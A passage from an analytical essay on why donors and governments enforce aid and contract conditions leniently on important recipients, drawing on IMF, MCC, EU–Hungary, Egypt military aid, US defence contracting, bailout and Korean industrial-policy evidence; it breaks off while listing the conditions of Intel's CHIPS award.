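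Domestic politics also mattered in Stone's African data. Governments at greater risk of falling were suspended for longer, probably because a minister who expects to lose office soon has little reason to start an unpopular reform. The IMF was tougher on right-wing governments than on left-wing ones with similar policies and connections, and suspended those on the far right for at least four months longer than those on the far left. Stone suggests that it pushed harder where it expected less resistance to reform. Unequal enforcement can therefore be a sensible use of leverage as well as a favour to an ally.

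But Dollar and Svensson's finding doesn't show what a credible threat to withhold money could achieve. If borrowers knew that lenders usually paid anyway, more effort by the lender would make little difference, and domestic politics would explain most of the variation in reform. To find out, researchers would need to observe governments that believed the threat, but the important borrowers in these studies had good reason to doubt it.

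Researchers also disagree about whether the reforms are worth enforcing. James Vreeland found that taking part in IMF programmes reduced growth and shifted income away from the poor, and he blamed the conditions. If he is right, leniency spares an ally's citizens some harm, and countries without a powerful patron suffer most from strict enforcement. Stone argues that programmes fail because lenders don't enforce the conditions. If Stone is right, leniency harms the allies' citizens instead.

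## Aid schemes with fixed rules, and their waivers

The IMF and the World Bank leave much of their enforcement to the judgement of staff and boards. Legislators who distrust such judgement can write conditions into law and limit who may waive them. The US Congress did this for the Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC) and, more loosely, for part of its military aid to Egypt. The European Union did it for payments to its own members, and Hungary became the main test case.

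### The Millennium Challenge Corporation's scorecard

Liberia passed the MCC scorecard for fiscal year 2026. According to AllAfrica's *Liberia Passes MCC 2026 Scorecard* (2026), it met 12 of the 22 indicators, one more than the minimum, and passed the compulsory tests on personal freedom and corruption. It passed on freedom of information, where it ranked at the 98th percentile among countries with similar incomes, and on women in the economy (68th percentile). It failed on child health (36th percentile) and employment opportunities (9th percentile).

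Because the rule counts only passes, the margin by which a country passes or fails an indicator doesn't matter. Liberia could climb from the 9th percentile to the 40th on employment without changing its total, but it would fail the scorecard if it slipped below the median on two of the indicators it now passes. Governments therefore gain most from reforms that move an indicator across the median, and a country that passes only four indicators has little reason to work on a fifth.

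Passing the scorecard only gets a country considered. The Millennium Challenge Corporation's *Selection Criteria and Methodology Report for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) also allows the agency's board to weigh opportunities for American business, security and foreign policy, so strategic importance can help a country that clears the personal freedom threshold. But the board will not consider a country below that threshold, such as Egypt, for a compact, the agency's main type of grant.

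In December 2025 the board of the Millennium Challenge Corporation newly selected one country, Ecuador, for a compact. Its *Report on the Selection of Eligible Countries for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) cites Ecuador's strong scorecard, but also the chance to strengthen American partnerships in the Western Hemisphere. The board picked Bolivia and Guatemala for threshold programs, which support countries that fall short of the compact requirements but show commitment to meeting them. It described Guatemala as an "important anchor" of American relations with Central America. The agency's rules expressly allow such reasons, but these selections suggest that the board uses the scores more to rule countries out than to choose among the rest.

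The agency departed more clearly from the scores in Côte d'Ivoire. A former US ambassador describes the case in the Atlantic Council's *The 'MCC Effect' is real. The Trump administration must not overlook it*. After winning a compact, the country moved into a higher income group and failed the scorecard in its first year there. The agency kept working with it, and the country soon passed. This leniency is easy to defend, because the country failed against tougher competition and a strict cut-off would have punished it for its economic growth.

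### Whether countries reform in order to pass

Economists have tested whether the scorecard itself caused reforms. Johnson and Zajonc (2006), in *Can Foreign Aid Create an Incentive for Good Governance?*, estimated that potential recipients improved about 25% more indicators after the agency's creation than before, allowing for general trends. Öhler, Nunnenkamp and Dreher (2012), in *Does Conditionality Work?*, looked only at control of corruption. They found that governments responded strongly soon after the United States announced the scheme, but that the response weakened as they became less sure when the money would come and how much they would get. The earlier model of compliance would predict this weakening, since doubts about the reward make reform less worthwhile.

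Both results should be read with some caution because several indicators rely on experts' perceptions. A government might improve its rating by courting the experts, or simply by announcing reforms.

*When Do Governments Trade Domestic Reforms for External Rewards?* (Parks and Davis, 2019) examines how governments' responses differed, rather than the average effect. Côte d'Ivoire apparently responded strongly. According to the former ambassador, the country was far from passing the scorecard when President Alassane Ouattara took office in 2011, but he made it a priority and the country passed within a few years. Its compact eventually grew to more than $536 million. However, Ouattara was an economist and former deputy head of the IMF who wanted foreign investment, so he might have made many of the same reforms without the scorecard.

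### The agency after the cuts of 2025

The Trump administration's review of foreign aid put the agency's survival in doubt. In August 2025 its board recommended that a compact with Mozambique go ahead, according to AllAfrica's *Mozambique and U.S. Sign Agreement Valued At Over U.S.$500 Million*. The United States is contributing $500 million and Mozambique $37.5 million. The board ended other projects.

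The Millennium Challenge Corporation used to describe its purpose as reducing global poverty through economic growth. Its *Guide to the MCC Scorecard Indicators for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) says that the agency advances "America's economic and strategic interests", and the selection criteria for the same fiscal year include a country's potential to advance "America First priorities". Devex reported that the new scorecards loosened key criteria, notably on corruption, where a country that fails can now make up for it by passing on government accountability.

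The agency could reasonably answer that these changes kept it alive while the administration dismantled USAID, and that compacts still go to countries with decent records. But the changes also show a weakness in fixed rules. An agency that publishes new criteria every year can give strategy more weight by changing them, without needing a waiver.

A recipient can also lose part of a grant for reasons unrelated to its performance. In July 2026 Belize signed a revised version of its $125 million compact, which moved $20 million from education to energy and required Belize to contribute more. The government's press release, published in The San Pedro Sun as *Government of Belize Signs Modified MCC Compact to Strengthen Investments in Education* (2026), attributes the changes to the American aid review and mentions no failure by Belize. If Öhler, Nunnenkamp and Dreher are right about uncertainty,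 such revisions will weaken other countries' incentive to reform.

### The EU's money for Hungary

The EU can withhold funds from a member state under three laws, and it used all three against Hungary. European Law Blog's *Who Bears the Costs of Systemic Rule of Law Breaches?* puts the total withheld at over €30 billion.

Under the Conditionality Regulation, the Council, where national governments vote, can suspend payments by qualified majority when breaches of the rule of law put the EU budget at risk. In December 2022 it suspended €6.3 billion meant for Hungary's regional development because of weaknesses in public procurement, anti-corruption work and conflict-of-interest rules. Hungary had no veto. The Council also barred new EU research and exchange grants to 21 Hungarian universities that Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's government had handed to trusts. The government had appointed many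 of its own politicians to the trusts' boards for indefinite terms.

Under the Common Provisions Regulation, the European Commission, the EU's executive, withholds funds from a country that does not meet "enabling conditions". One condition is respect for the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which in Hungary's case required reforms to protect the independence of judges. Money from the EU's pandemic recovery fund depended on a further list of reforms.

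#### The release of December 2023

On 13 December 2023 the Commission authorised the payment of about €10.2 billion under the Common Provisions Regulation, in a decision it did not publish, according to eucrim's *Spotlight AG*. EU leaders were about to hold a summit at which they needed Orbán's cooperation on Ukraine. Daniel Freund, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped to start the court case against the Commission, notes in *Hearing at the European Court of Justice begins* (2025) that the approval came only hours before the summit, and asks whether the Commission was buying Orbán's consent.

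At a hearing in October 2025, the Commission argued that it had to release the money because Hungary had completed the agreed steps on judicial independence, according to Adevărul's *Ungaria riscă să returneze 10 miliarde de euro către UE*. This is a serious argument, because a funder also undermines its conditions if it adds new requirements after the recipient has met the old ones. The Commission can also point out that the €6.3 billion stayed frozen. Parliament's lawyers replied that the Commission had assessed the reforms too narrowly and should have considered wider rule-of-law problems in Hungary.

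In February 2026 Tamara Ćapeta, an advocate general who advises the EU's highest court, recommended that the judges annul the release. In her view Hungary had not met all the requirements, and the Commission owed Hungary and EU citizens an explanation. But she recommended rejecting Parliament's claim that the Commission had misused its powers, because Parliament had not substantiated it well enough, according to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union (2026). Her opinion therefore supports the view that the Commission paid too early, but not that it did so to win Orbán's vote. The opinion does not bind the judges, and the case was still pending when European Law Blog discussed it in autumn 2026.

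Ćapeta would also give EU institutions discretion in choosing which reforms to require, but essentially none in judging whether a country has carried them out. If the Court agrees, officials who want to favour an important government will find it easier to ask for less at the start than to overlook a breach later. The World Bank's switch to requiring borrowers to meet conditions before payment had a similar effect.

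Orbán accused the EU of the opposite bias. In Daily News Hungary's *Orbán calls repayment 'absurd' as EU court opinion questions EUR 10 billion*, he says that Hungary became a target because it had departed from "the European elite's script". On this account, the EU was stricter than its rules required because of a strategic disagreement. The General Court, which ranks below the Court of Justice, has since ruled on one part of the freeze, dismissing challenges from six of the universities in September 2026. It rejected the Council's argument that judges should look only for obvious errors, reviewed the decision in full and upheld it. That weakens Orbán's complaint as it applies to the universities, but the judgments did not cover the rest of the money.

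#### The change of government in 2026

Orbán lost the April 2026 election to Péter Magyar, who had made recovering the EU money a priority. On 29 May Magyar met Commission President Ursula von der Leyen to agree on the release of €16.4 billion. Euronews (2026) reported that both denied the money depended on Hungary lifting its veto on Ukraine.

In October the Council lifted its 2022 measures, but Hungary could still recover only €4.2 billion of the original €6.3 billion. According to Infostart's *Újabb milliárdok érkeznek Magyarországra az unióból, a diákok is örülhetnek* (2026), Hungary had lost the rest or moved it to other uses. The freeze therefore cost Hungary up to €2.1 billion permanently. The EU also continued a separate procedure, opened in 2018, that could suspend Hungary's voting rights.

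In November the Commission approved Hungary's claim for €10 billion from the recovery fund. According to HotNews.ro's *Fondurile PNRR integrale ale Ungariei, de 10.000.000.000 de euro, deblocate*, the Commission found that the new government had satisfactorily completed 126 of 127 agreed measures, including joining the European Public Prosecutor's Office and making public procurement more transparent. The government has two months to complete the remaining measure, a report on how well Hungary's tax rules work. Sources quoted in Euronews' *Commission partially clears Hungary's €10bn cash on rule of law* (2026) expected any penalty to be "minimal".

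Within the same few months, Hungary adopted the reforms and became easier for the EU to work with on Ukraine. Either change could explain why the EU released the money so quickly. Reform is the better-documented explanation, because there is a detailed list of completed measures. But a new government made most of the reforms, which fits Dollar and Svensson's finding that domestic politics largely determines whether reform programmes succeed. The freeze on EU money may have helped Magyar win, or he may have won for other reasons and then found the EU's conditions easy to accept.

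### Human rights and Egypt's military aid

Since fiscal year 2012, Congress has made part of Egypt's military aid depend on progress towards democracy and human rights, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *U.S. Foreign Aid to Egypt*. In almost every year, it has also let the administration waive the conditions on national security grounds. For some years, Egypt lost little aid as a result. In 2018, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo released $195 million from fiscal year 2016 before Egypt had met the conditions, according to the Middle East Democracy Center's *Human Rights Conditions on U.S. Military Aid to Egypt* (2018).

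Human Rights Watch (2022) called the Biden administration the first to adhere to the conditions but criticised it for withholding too little. The table gives the main decisions, in millions of dollars. The administration usually announced them about a year after the fiscal year in question.

| Fiscal year | Tied to human rights | Released | Withheld or blocked | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
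| 2020 | 300 | 170 | 130 | The administration released over half although Egypt had not met the conditions |
| 2021 | 300 | 95 | 205 | The administration withheld 130, and a senator blocked another 75 |
| 2022 | 320 | 235 | 85 | The administration waived the conditions on 235 but could not certify progress on political prisoners for 85 |
| 2023 | 320 | 320 | 0 | The administration waived the conditions on 225 and certified progress for 95 |

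The 2020 figures come from Freedom House (2021), the 2021 figures from the Middle East Democracy Center (2024), the 2022 figures from Trends MENA, and the 2023 figures from Human Rights Watch (2024).

Some of the released money apparently never reached Egypt. The Congressional Research Service's total for 2020 to 2022 is $235 million higher than the sums withheld or blocked in the table. The administration released exactly that amount by waiver for 2022, so the money was probably blocked or redirected afterwards. The same apparently happened to the $95 million certified for 2023. Counting only the administration's announcements would therefore make the United States look more lenient than it was.

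Even so, Egypt could expect roughly $980 million a year however it treated its prisoners. The administration also approved a possible sale of air defence radars and C-130 transport aircraft to Egypt before it confirmed in 2022 that it would withhold $130 million.

Congress allowed a waiver for one part of the conditional aid to Egypt but not for the part tied to political prisoners. For 2022 the administration withheld only the $85 million for which it had no waiver. For 2023 it released that part too, by certifying progress. Removing the waiver therefore led to enforcement in the first year, but in the second the outcome depended on how officials judged Egypt's progress.

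The Gaza war began between those two decisions, and the United States came to rely heavily on Egypt as a mediator. This raised Egypt's strategic value, so under the earlier test of credibility we would expect more leniency. The administration maintains that Egypt really had made progress on political prisoners. Egypt had begun releasing some in 2022, but human rights groups thought the repression continued. Sarah Yager of Human Rights Watch said the decision "only adds to impunity" for the Egyptian government. The administration's certification can't settle whether the progress was real, because the officials who judged it also needed Egypt's help.

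The administration wanted to release $75 million in aid to Egypt for fiscal year 2021. Senator Patrick Leahy, a senior member of the committee that controls spending, did not think Egypt had made the "clear and consistent" progress the law required, and he blocked the money until it went back to the US Treasury.

### What went with enforcement

Egypt allows an unusually direct comparison because the United States refuses it a compact under one set of rules and gives it military aid under another. Public scores from outside organisations and a threshold without a waiver plausibly explain part of the difference. But Washington also gives up little by refusing Egypt a compact, because it already supports the country through military aid. The agency that awards compacts may be able to keep strict rules partly because the government has a more flexible way to support the countries it needs most.

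How easily a donor can replace a recipient could also explain much of the pattern. The Millennium Challenge Corporation has dozens of candidates, so when it refuses one country a grant, it can usually spend the money in another. The EU has no substitute for Hungary's vote on decisions that require unanimity, and the United States has none for Egypt, which borders Gaza and controls the Suez Canal. The scheme with the strictest rules also has the recipients that are easiest to replace, so comparing the three schemes cannot separate the effect of strict rules from that of replaceable recipients.

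Comparisons within each scheme give somewhat better evidence that a second decision-maker helps enforce conditions. Leahy stopped a payment that the administration had approved. The Commission released €10.2 billion for Hungary by its own unpublished decision, while the €6.3 billion that only a vote of national governments could unfreeze remained suspended. However, Orbán's government had done more to satisfy the Commission on judicial independence than on corruption, which may also help explain the difference.

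The EU's courts have so far done more to uphold a freeze than to prevent an early release. Ćapeta gave her opinion 26 months after the Commission released the money, and Orbán lost office two months later. If the Court annuls the decision, the Commission could recover the money by reducing other payments to Hungary, but the cost would fall on the government that carried out the reforms. The risk of annulment might still make the Commission more careful next time, or at least lead it to publish its reasons.

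Three schemes are too few to rank these features, especially since the schemes are well known partly because their conditions caused public disputes. Schemes whose officials quietly ignored the rules, or whose recipients always complied, would attract less attention. The comparison of Egypt's waivable and non-waivable aid covers only two years of decisions. It shows that removing a waiver can change an outcome, but not how often it does, or whether it would do so for a recipient that the giver needed even more.

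## Public contracts, penalties and bailouts for important firms

Governments have more power over firms than over other countries. The US government can prosecute a contractor, which it can't do to Egypt, and it can also fine the firm, bar it from new work or let it go bankrupt. If it still spares important firms, a lack of legal tools is unlikely to be the reason. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, where federal agencies award contracts worth over $400 billion a year and publish detailed data on them.

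### Three reasons to spare a firm

A government may treat a firm leniently because the firm has political connections, is strategically important, or does work nobody else can do. These reasons are separate, though all three often apply to the largest defence contractors. A bank with many competitors can still be important because its collapse could spread losses to other banks. The only maker of an obscure aircraft part may be hard to replace even if it has no political connections.

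In the earlier test of credibility, importance raises *S* and a lack of substitutes lowers *a*. A connection changes neither, but it gives an official or politician a private reason to pay. With the earlier numbers, a government that values a recipient at 40 gets 25 from withholding and 20 from paying, so it would withhold. An official who expects a further benefit worth 10 from the firm's goodwill would get 30 from paying, and so would rather pay.

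The remedies also differ. Limits on lobbying would weaken connections but would do little where only a few companies can supply what the government wants, as with the most advanced chips or AI models. Keeping a second supplier in business would make the first easier to replace.

### Penalties for fraud

Karpoff, Lee and Vendrzyk (1999), in *Defense procurement fraud, penalties, and contractor influence*, studied how share prices responded to press reports of investigations, indictments and suspensions for fraud in military procurement. After adjusting for movements in the wider market, they found that share prices fell on such news, but significantly less for the top 100 defence contractors than for others. The difference remained after they controlled for firm size, the characteristics of the fraud and whether the firm had offended before.

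Investors seem to have judged the risk correctly. Contractors outside the top 100 went on to lose government revenue, while the revenue of those in the top 100 hardly changed. The fall in a firm's share price shows roughly what investors expect a penalty to cost. If losing its government work would cut a firm's value by 30% and its shares fall by 3%, investors are acting as if the chance of that loss were about 10%, leaving aside fines and legal costs.

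Karpoff and colleagues call the top-ranked firms "influential", but a firm's rank doesn't show why the government spares it. The biggest contractors probably employ the most lobbyists, but they also build the most important weapons and have the fewest rivals. Controlling for size helps to rule out the possibility that one scandal does less damage to a large firm, but it can't separate the effects of lobbying, military importance and limited competition.

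Agencies can also suspend a firm from new contracts or debar it for a set period. *Federal Contractor Misconduct* (2002), by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), covers the 43 largest contractors of fiscal year 1999, which together received over 45% of all contract dollars. Courts had convicted 16 of them of 28 crimes since 1990, according to CorpWatch's *Companies Break Law, Still Win Big Government Contracts*. The government had suspended or debarred only one of the 43, General Electric, so at least 15 of the 16 convicted firms were not excluded. General Electric's suspension lasted five days, when 18 months to three years was typical. Stone found that IMF suspensions also ended sooner for countries with powerful patrons.

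According to later POGO figures, in a release that Common Dreams (2010) published, the top 100 contractors had accumulated 642 instances of misconduct and over $18.7 billion in penalties since 1995. They received more than $296 billion in contracts in fiscal year 2009 alone, so about 15 years of penalties came to roughly 6% of one year's business.

POGO's counts include pending as well as resolved cases, and they do not compare large contractors with small firms that committed similar offences. They establish that exclusion was rare for large contractors in the 1990s, but the evidence that agencies treat large firms more leniently than small ones comes from Karpoff and colleagues. There is little information on more recent years. The Federation of American Scientists' *Defense Contracting Fraud* describes a Defense Department report on 2013 to 2017 that named nine firms as debarred or suspended.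 The department did not identify the other offenders, so outsiders could not easily tell how many large contractors it had spared.

Agencies can also penalize a firm without barring it. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2019), in *Fraud Allegations and Government Contracting*, studied 296 whistleblower allegations made between 2000 and 2012 under the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf and keep up to 30% of the money recovered. Because the allegations came at different times, the researchers could compare the change in an agency's contracts with accused firms to the change for other firms over the same period.

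After an allegation, agencies did not reduce the total value of their contracts with the accused firm, but they replaced about 14% of its cost-plus contracts with fixed-price ones. Under a cost-plus contract, the government pays the firm's reported costs plus a profit, so the firm can gain by inflating them. Under a fixed-price contract, the firm bears any overrun. If the case ended in a settlement, agencies then cut the value of their contracts with the firm by about 15%.

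This is a reasonable way to treat an accusation that may be false. The government declines to pursue most whistleblower cases, and contractors have long complained that even a weak accusation is expensive. Herbert Fenster, a lawyer for contractors, told the Los Angeles Times (1995) that the vast majority of fraud investigations led nowhere and that innocent companies settled to avoid litigation and bad publicity. If he was right, some of the firms that lost 15% of their contracts had done nothing wrong.

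Heese and Pérez-Cavazos's result and the finding that influential contractors escape almost unharmed can both be true, because the 15% is an average over all the firms that settled. If the most important contractors lost nothing, the others lost 30% and each group held half of the contracts, the average would be 15%. The two studies also cover different cases. Newspapers tend to report the most visible or sensational allegations, whereas Heese and Pérez-Cavazos obtained whistleblower suits directly from court filings.

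### Bonuses for disappointing work

The Defense Department also tries to improve performance with award fees, which are bonuses that officials grant after judging a contractor's work. They are meant for projects where officials can't set objective targets for cost, schedule or technical performance. *Defense Acquisitions* (2005), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the department had paid billions of dollars in award and incentive fees regardless of how the acquisitions turned out.

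In testimony the following year, GAO estimated that the award fees on the contracts it had studied totaled $8 billion. This figure includes fees for projects that met or exceeded the department's expectations as well as those that fell short, though people sometimes quote it as if the whole amount were wasted. GAO objected that the fees bore too little relation to the results.

GAO gave several reasons. Officials often judged contractors on criteria that had little to do with cost, schedule or whether the equipment worked. They paid much of the available fee for work that their own plans described as merely "acceptable" or "average". They also gave contractors another chance to earn fees they had missed. If officials award 70% of a $10 million fee, carry the remaining $3 million into the next period and again award 70%, the contractor receives $9.1 million for work that they twice judged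 to be worth 70%.

Officials could reply that a late project does not always mean bad work, because the department may have changed the design halfway through and the contractor may have coped well. Award fees exist partly to allow for such judgements. But the department had not compiled the data needed to check its belief that the fees improved performance, so it could not show that its officials had judged well.

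Congress later enforced the standard itself in at least one important programme, the Joint Strike Fighter (now the F-35). According to GAO's *Using Award and Incentive Fees Appropriately*, Congress cut the programme's budget for one year by almost $65 million because the programme office had carried unpaid fees into later periods. As with Senator Leahy and Egypt's military aid, someone outside the agency removed money that officials had wanted to keep available for the recipient.

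The award fees are better evidence of general leniency than of favouritism towards important firms, because GAO did not report whether contractors with better connections or fewer rivals received more generous fees. Officials may have been equally lenient with everyone, just as aid managers tend to spend their budgets whether or not recipients reform.

### Renegotiating the contract

Firms may avoid breaching a contract by renegotiating it. *Political Influence and the Renegotiation of Government Contracts* (Brogaard, Denes and colleagues, 2021) found that politically connected firms bid low to win federal work and then successfully renegotiated the amounts, deadlines and incentives. For example, a connected firm might bid $90 million against a rival's $100 million and later persuade the agency to pay $110 million. The connected firm would still look cheaper to anyone who compared only the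 bids.

Brogaard and colleagues used the sudden deaths and resignations of local politicians to separate the effect of a firm's political connections from the effects of its importance and a lack of substitutes, which a ranking of contractors cannot do. When a politician dies or resigns, a connected firm loses that connection but keeps the same factories, products and competitors. If its renegotiations then become less successful, the lost connection is the likely cause. The finding held across industries and types of contract.

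In an earlier working paper, *Political Influence and Government Investment*, Brogaard, Denes and Duchin (2016) reached a similar conclusion using a different method. They compared firms that had backed narrow election winners with firms that had backed narrow losers, which should otherwise be similar, and also used the increase in federal spending under the 2009 Recovery Act. Firms with political influence won more and larger contracts, with weaker competition and looser oversight. The extra work improved the firms' performance and output, but the lax terms made them less efficient. Ferris, Houston and Javakhadze (2019), in *It is a Sweetheart of a Deal*, also found that firms making larger political contributions received favourable terms more often. That correlation is weaker evidence, because firms that matter to the government for other reasons may also donate more.

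Renegotiation often involves no wrongdoing, and public agencies may have to do more of it than companies. *Contractual Rigidity and Political Contestability* compares public bodies' purchasing contracts with similar contracts between private firms. The public contracts changed more often, especially where politicians faced strong competition. In the paper's model, a private buyer can adapt informally when circumstances change, but a public official who did so would risk an attack from political opponents, so the official writes a rigid contract and amends it formally. Public scrutiny can therefore lead to frequent renegotiation, but it doesn't alone explain why connected firms do better at renegotiating than other firms.

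### Rescues

Governments can also set conditions for rescuing firms in serious trouble. *Political Connections and Corporate Bailouts* (Faccio, Masulis and McConnell, 2006) compared each of 450 politically connected firms in 35 countries with an unconnected firm in a similar industry and of similar market value, usually in the same country. In most of the connected firms, a top officer or large shareholder was a head of state, minister or member of parliament at the start of 1997. For instance, the Italian senator Giovanni Agnelli chaired the holding company that controlled Fiat.

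Between 1997 and 2002, governments rescued 51 of the connected firms (11.3%) and 20 of the others (4.4%). The connected firms did not get into trouble noticeably more often. Their average profitability was about the same as the other firms' in four of the six years, worse in one and better in one. Malaysia accounted for 17 of the 51 rescues. The link between connections and rescues remained when Faccio and colleagues left Malaysia out, although in one version of the analysis it was significant only at the 10% level.

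Larger firms were also more likely to be rescued, perhaps because they matter more to the economy or because politicians want their workers' votes. Faccio and colleagues included market value and the number of employees together, but the two were so closely correlated that neither was significant. They accept that the data fit either explanation. The link between political connections and rescues grew stronger when they excluded banks, so fear of a banking collapse is unlikely to explain it.

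Governments may have paid for some of these rescues with money from international lenders. The model by Faccio and colleagues predicts that governments without an IMF or World Bank loan would rescue 4.9% of connected firms and 2.2% of others. With a loan, the figures are 18.8% and 9.2%. Faccio and colleagues conclude that connected firms benefit disproportionately, because the gap grows from 2.7 to 9.6 percentage points. However, connected firms were roughly twice as likely as others to be rescued in both groups of countries, so their relative advantage did not grow. Countries also borrow from the IMF during crises, when more firms need saving, so the loans themselves may not explain the higher rescue rates.

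Two years after being rescued, firms with connections had an annual return on assets 6.2 percentage points below that of comparable firms, while rescued firms without connections did slightly better than their own comparison firms. The connected firms' average debt rose from 38% of assets two years before the rescue to 52% two years after. Lenders apparently expected the government to step in again, which fits Kornai's account of a soft budget constraint. But a government might deliberately rescue a weak firm because its failure would do the most damage, so poor results alone don't prove favouritism.

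The American bank rescue of 2008 makes it easier to separate a firm's connections from its importance. Under the Capital Purchase Program, the Treasury invested $204.9 billion in 707 financial institutions. Banks sent two-page applications to their regulators, which forwarded the promising ones to the Treasury for a final decision. Duchin and Sosyura (2011), in *The Politics of Government Investment*, identified 424 applications from publicly listed banks, of which officials approved 337.

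Officials approved 86.0% of applications from banks with a director who had worked in a relevant part of government, and 76.6% of the rest. After controls for the banks' finances, the advantage was 9.1 percentage points. Banks based in the district of a member of a key congressional finance committee had an advantage of 6.3 points. On an index that combined these ties with lobbying and campaign contributions, the approval rate was 87.5% for the most connected quarter of banks and 74.1% for the least connected.

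Connected banks still had an advantage when Duchin and Sosyura tried to rule out importance as the explanation. They left out the eight largest recipients, including Citigroup and Goldman Sachs, which the government might have funded regardless of their connections. They also compared banks of similar size in the same state, and tested measures of how much each bank's distress would endanger the financial system.

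They then looked for the same advantage among banks whose connections should not have mattered. Some had employed a connected director in 2006–2007 but not during the rescue. Others had lobbied agencies with no role in the programme, or had donated to candidates who lost. These ties had little effect on approvals. That makes it less likely that connected banks were simply better banks, although the researchers had to approximate regulators' confidential ratings from public accounts.

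Investments in connected banks did worse than the others, which suggests that connections did not benefit taxpayers by helping officials learn which banks were sound. After the rescue, the quarterly market-adjusted share returns of the most connected recipients fell by 1.4 percentage points relative to those of the least connected, although the two groups had performed about equally before it.

OneUnited, a Boston bank, is an extreme example. It received $12 million in December 2008, although its regulator had already ordered it to stop poor lending practices and abuses of executive pay. Representative Barney Frank, who chaired the House Financial Services Committee, acknowledged putting a provision into the bailout law to help the bank. OneUnited then missed every dividend payment it owed the Treasury in 2009 and 2010. Lehman Brothers, which was far larger and more important to the financial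 system, had failed in September 2008 without a government rescue.

### When punishing the supplier hurts the buyer

The best argument for leniency is that barring a sole supplier also harms the buyer. Suppose a contractor overcharges the navy by $20 million on a ship that no other yard can build. If barring the yard would delay the ship at a cost of $100 million, the navy would do better to recover the money, impose a fine and audit the yard more closely. Barring the yard might still be worthwhile if it deterred enough fraud by other contractors, but those with no rivals would know that the navy could seldom afford to bar them.

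In its report on contracting fraud, the Department of Defense (2011) argued that measures such as suspension are discretionary "and should remain so", because officials need to act early instead of relying on debarment after a conviction. This discretion can make enforcement stricter, since officials may suspend a firm before prosecutors have proved anything, but it also lets them spare a firm they need without saying so.

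Governments do punish important firms, but usually in ways that let them keep working. In 1990 Northrop, then building the B-2 stealth bomber, pleaded guilty to procurement fraud. In return, according to GAO's *Defense Procurement Fraud* (1992), prosecutors dropped other criminal investigations of the company in California. The court sealed part of the agreement, and both sides promised not to issue a press release, so other contractors could learn little from the case about what would happen to them if they committed fraud.

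Across 511 cases of fraud against the Defense Department between 1995 and 2018, with $13.5 billion in fines, the penalties had little or no relationship to whether contractors committed fraud again. Larger fines might work better, but a supplier without rivals could try to recover the cost by charging more for its next contract.

How much leniency results from a lack of substitutes is unknown, because none of these studies counts how many other firms could have done the work. Researchers could compare how an agency treats the same offence when it has one qualified supplier and when it has several, or how a firm is treated before and after a merger removes its only rival. They could also compare how an agency treats a single firm's different products. If the agency is lenient only because it has no alternative, it should protect the firm's contract for the one product that nobody else makes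 and exclude the firm from work that others can do. If the firm escapes exclusion from both, something else probably explains the leniency.

Using the same distinction, agencies could more credibly threaten to bar an offender only from contracts for which it has competitors, a partial cut like those to Egypt's military aid. The firm would lose real business, with little loss to the buyer. But this would have little effect on a company that earns nearly all its revenue from the one product that the government cannot buy elsewhere.

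## Industrial subsidies with performance conditions

Governments also subsidise industries that they consider vital to security or growth. A government that needs an industry doesn't necessarily need every firm in it, so it may be able to discipline individual firms while protecting the industry. South Korea in the 1960s and 1970s is the usual example of this succeeding. In the United States, the Commerce Department attached detailed conditions to an award to the chipmaker Intel in 2024, then dropped most of them nine months later in return for shares.

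### South Korea's export targets

Park Chung-hee took power in South Korea in 1961, and his government soon controlled the main banks. The state lent to exporters at well below market rates, and officials set export targets that Park reviewed at monthly meetings. Firms that exported more could borrow more, while those that missed their targets risked losing cheap credit and import licences and might face a tax audit.

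The economist Alice Amsden called this "discipline" in *Asia's Next Giant* (1989). In her account, many developing countries subsidised their firms, but Korea demanded performance in return and let badly run firms fail even in industries it wanted to expand. The carmaker Shinjin, for example, was larger than Hyundai's car company in the 1960s but struggled in the 1970s, and the government passed its stake in the business to Daewoo. Under the earlier test of credibility, the government needed a car industry but had good alternatives to Shinjin.

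Exports were also fairly easy to check, because customs officers recorded them and foreign buyers had no reason to favour a Korean firm. But a firm could meet its target by selling abroad at a loss and charging more at home, where the government protected it from imports.

In 1973 Park began a drive to build up heavy and chemical industries such as steel, shipbuilding and machinery, partly because the United States was withdrawing troops and he wanted Korea to be able to arm itself. *Manufacturing Revolutions* (Lane 2025) estimates the drive's effects using its start and its end in 1979. The targeted industries expanded and became more competitive internationally. Industries that bought their products also gained, and the benefits outlasted the policy.

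Lane's results are good evidence that the policy as a whole changed Korean industry, but they don't isolate the effect of the export targets. That would require comparing firms that received the same cheap credit with and without targets. Juhász, Lane and Rodrik (2024) describe recent research of this kind as less ambitious than earlier work, because it tests whether a policy changed behaviour as intended in a particular setting. It is harder to determine whether the gains justified the cost. In *Manufacturing revolutions*, his VoxDev summary of the study, Lane writes that economists have long disagreed about whether such policies were essential to East Asia's growth, and that many think favour-seeking undermined similar policies in Latin America and Africa.

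Critics of Amsden's account object that the government rescued favoured conglomerates anyway. In August 1972 Park issued an emergency decree that cut the interest on companies' debts to private moneylenders and postponed repayment, which helped the most indebted firms most. In the 1980s the government arranged mergers and new credit for troubled firms in heavy industry. A conglomerate that expected such help had a soft budget constraint even if it also had an export target.

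But a government can save a factory and still punish its owners. When Shinjin's business passed to Daewoo, car production and jobs could continue while Shinjin lost control. If owners expect to lose their firm in a rescue, the rescue need not weaken their incentive to perform. The 1972 decree instead imposed the loss on lenders and left the owners in place. Korea therefore seems to have enforced its conditions against some firms and protected others, and Lane's estimates cannot show which was more common.

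### The conditions in Intel's award

In November 2024 the Commerce Department awarded Intel up to $7.865 billion under the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law to bring chipmaking back to the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces CHIPS Incentives Award with Intel* (2024). The money was for factories in Arizona, New Mexico, Ohio and Oregon. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2024), a notice to investors, describes the main conditions:

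- Intel would receive money only as it reached milestones, such as finishing a building, producing chips or finding outside customers for its factories.
- If a project earned more than a set amount, Intel might have to share the excess with the government, up to 75% of the award for that project.
- After a serious breach, the department could suspend payments or demand repayment.
- Intel could not freely expand chipmaking in certain foreign countries, including China, or conduct joint research with certain foreign entities.
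- Intel had to spend at least $35 billion on research and development in the United States from 2024 to 2028, and it accepted limits on dividends and share buybacks.

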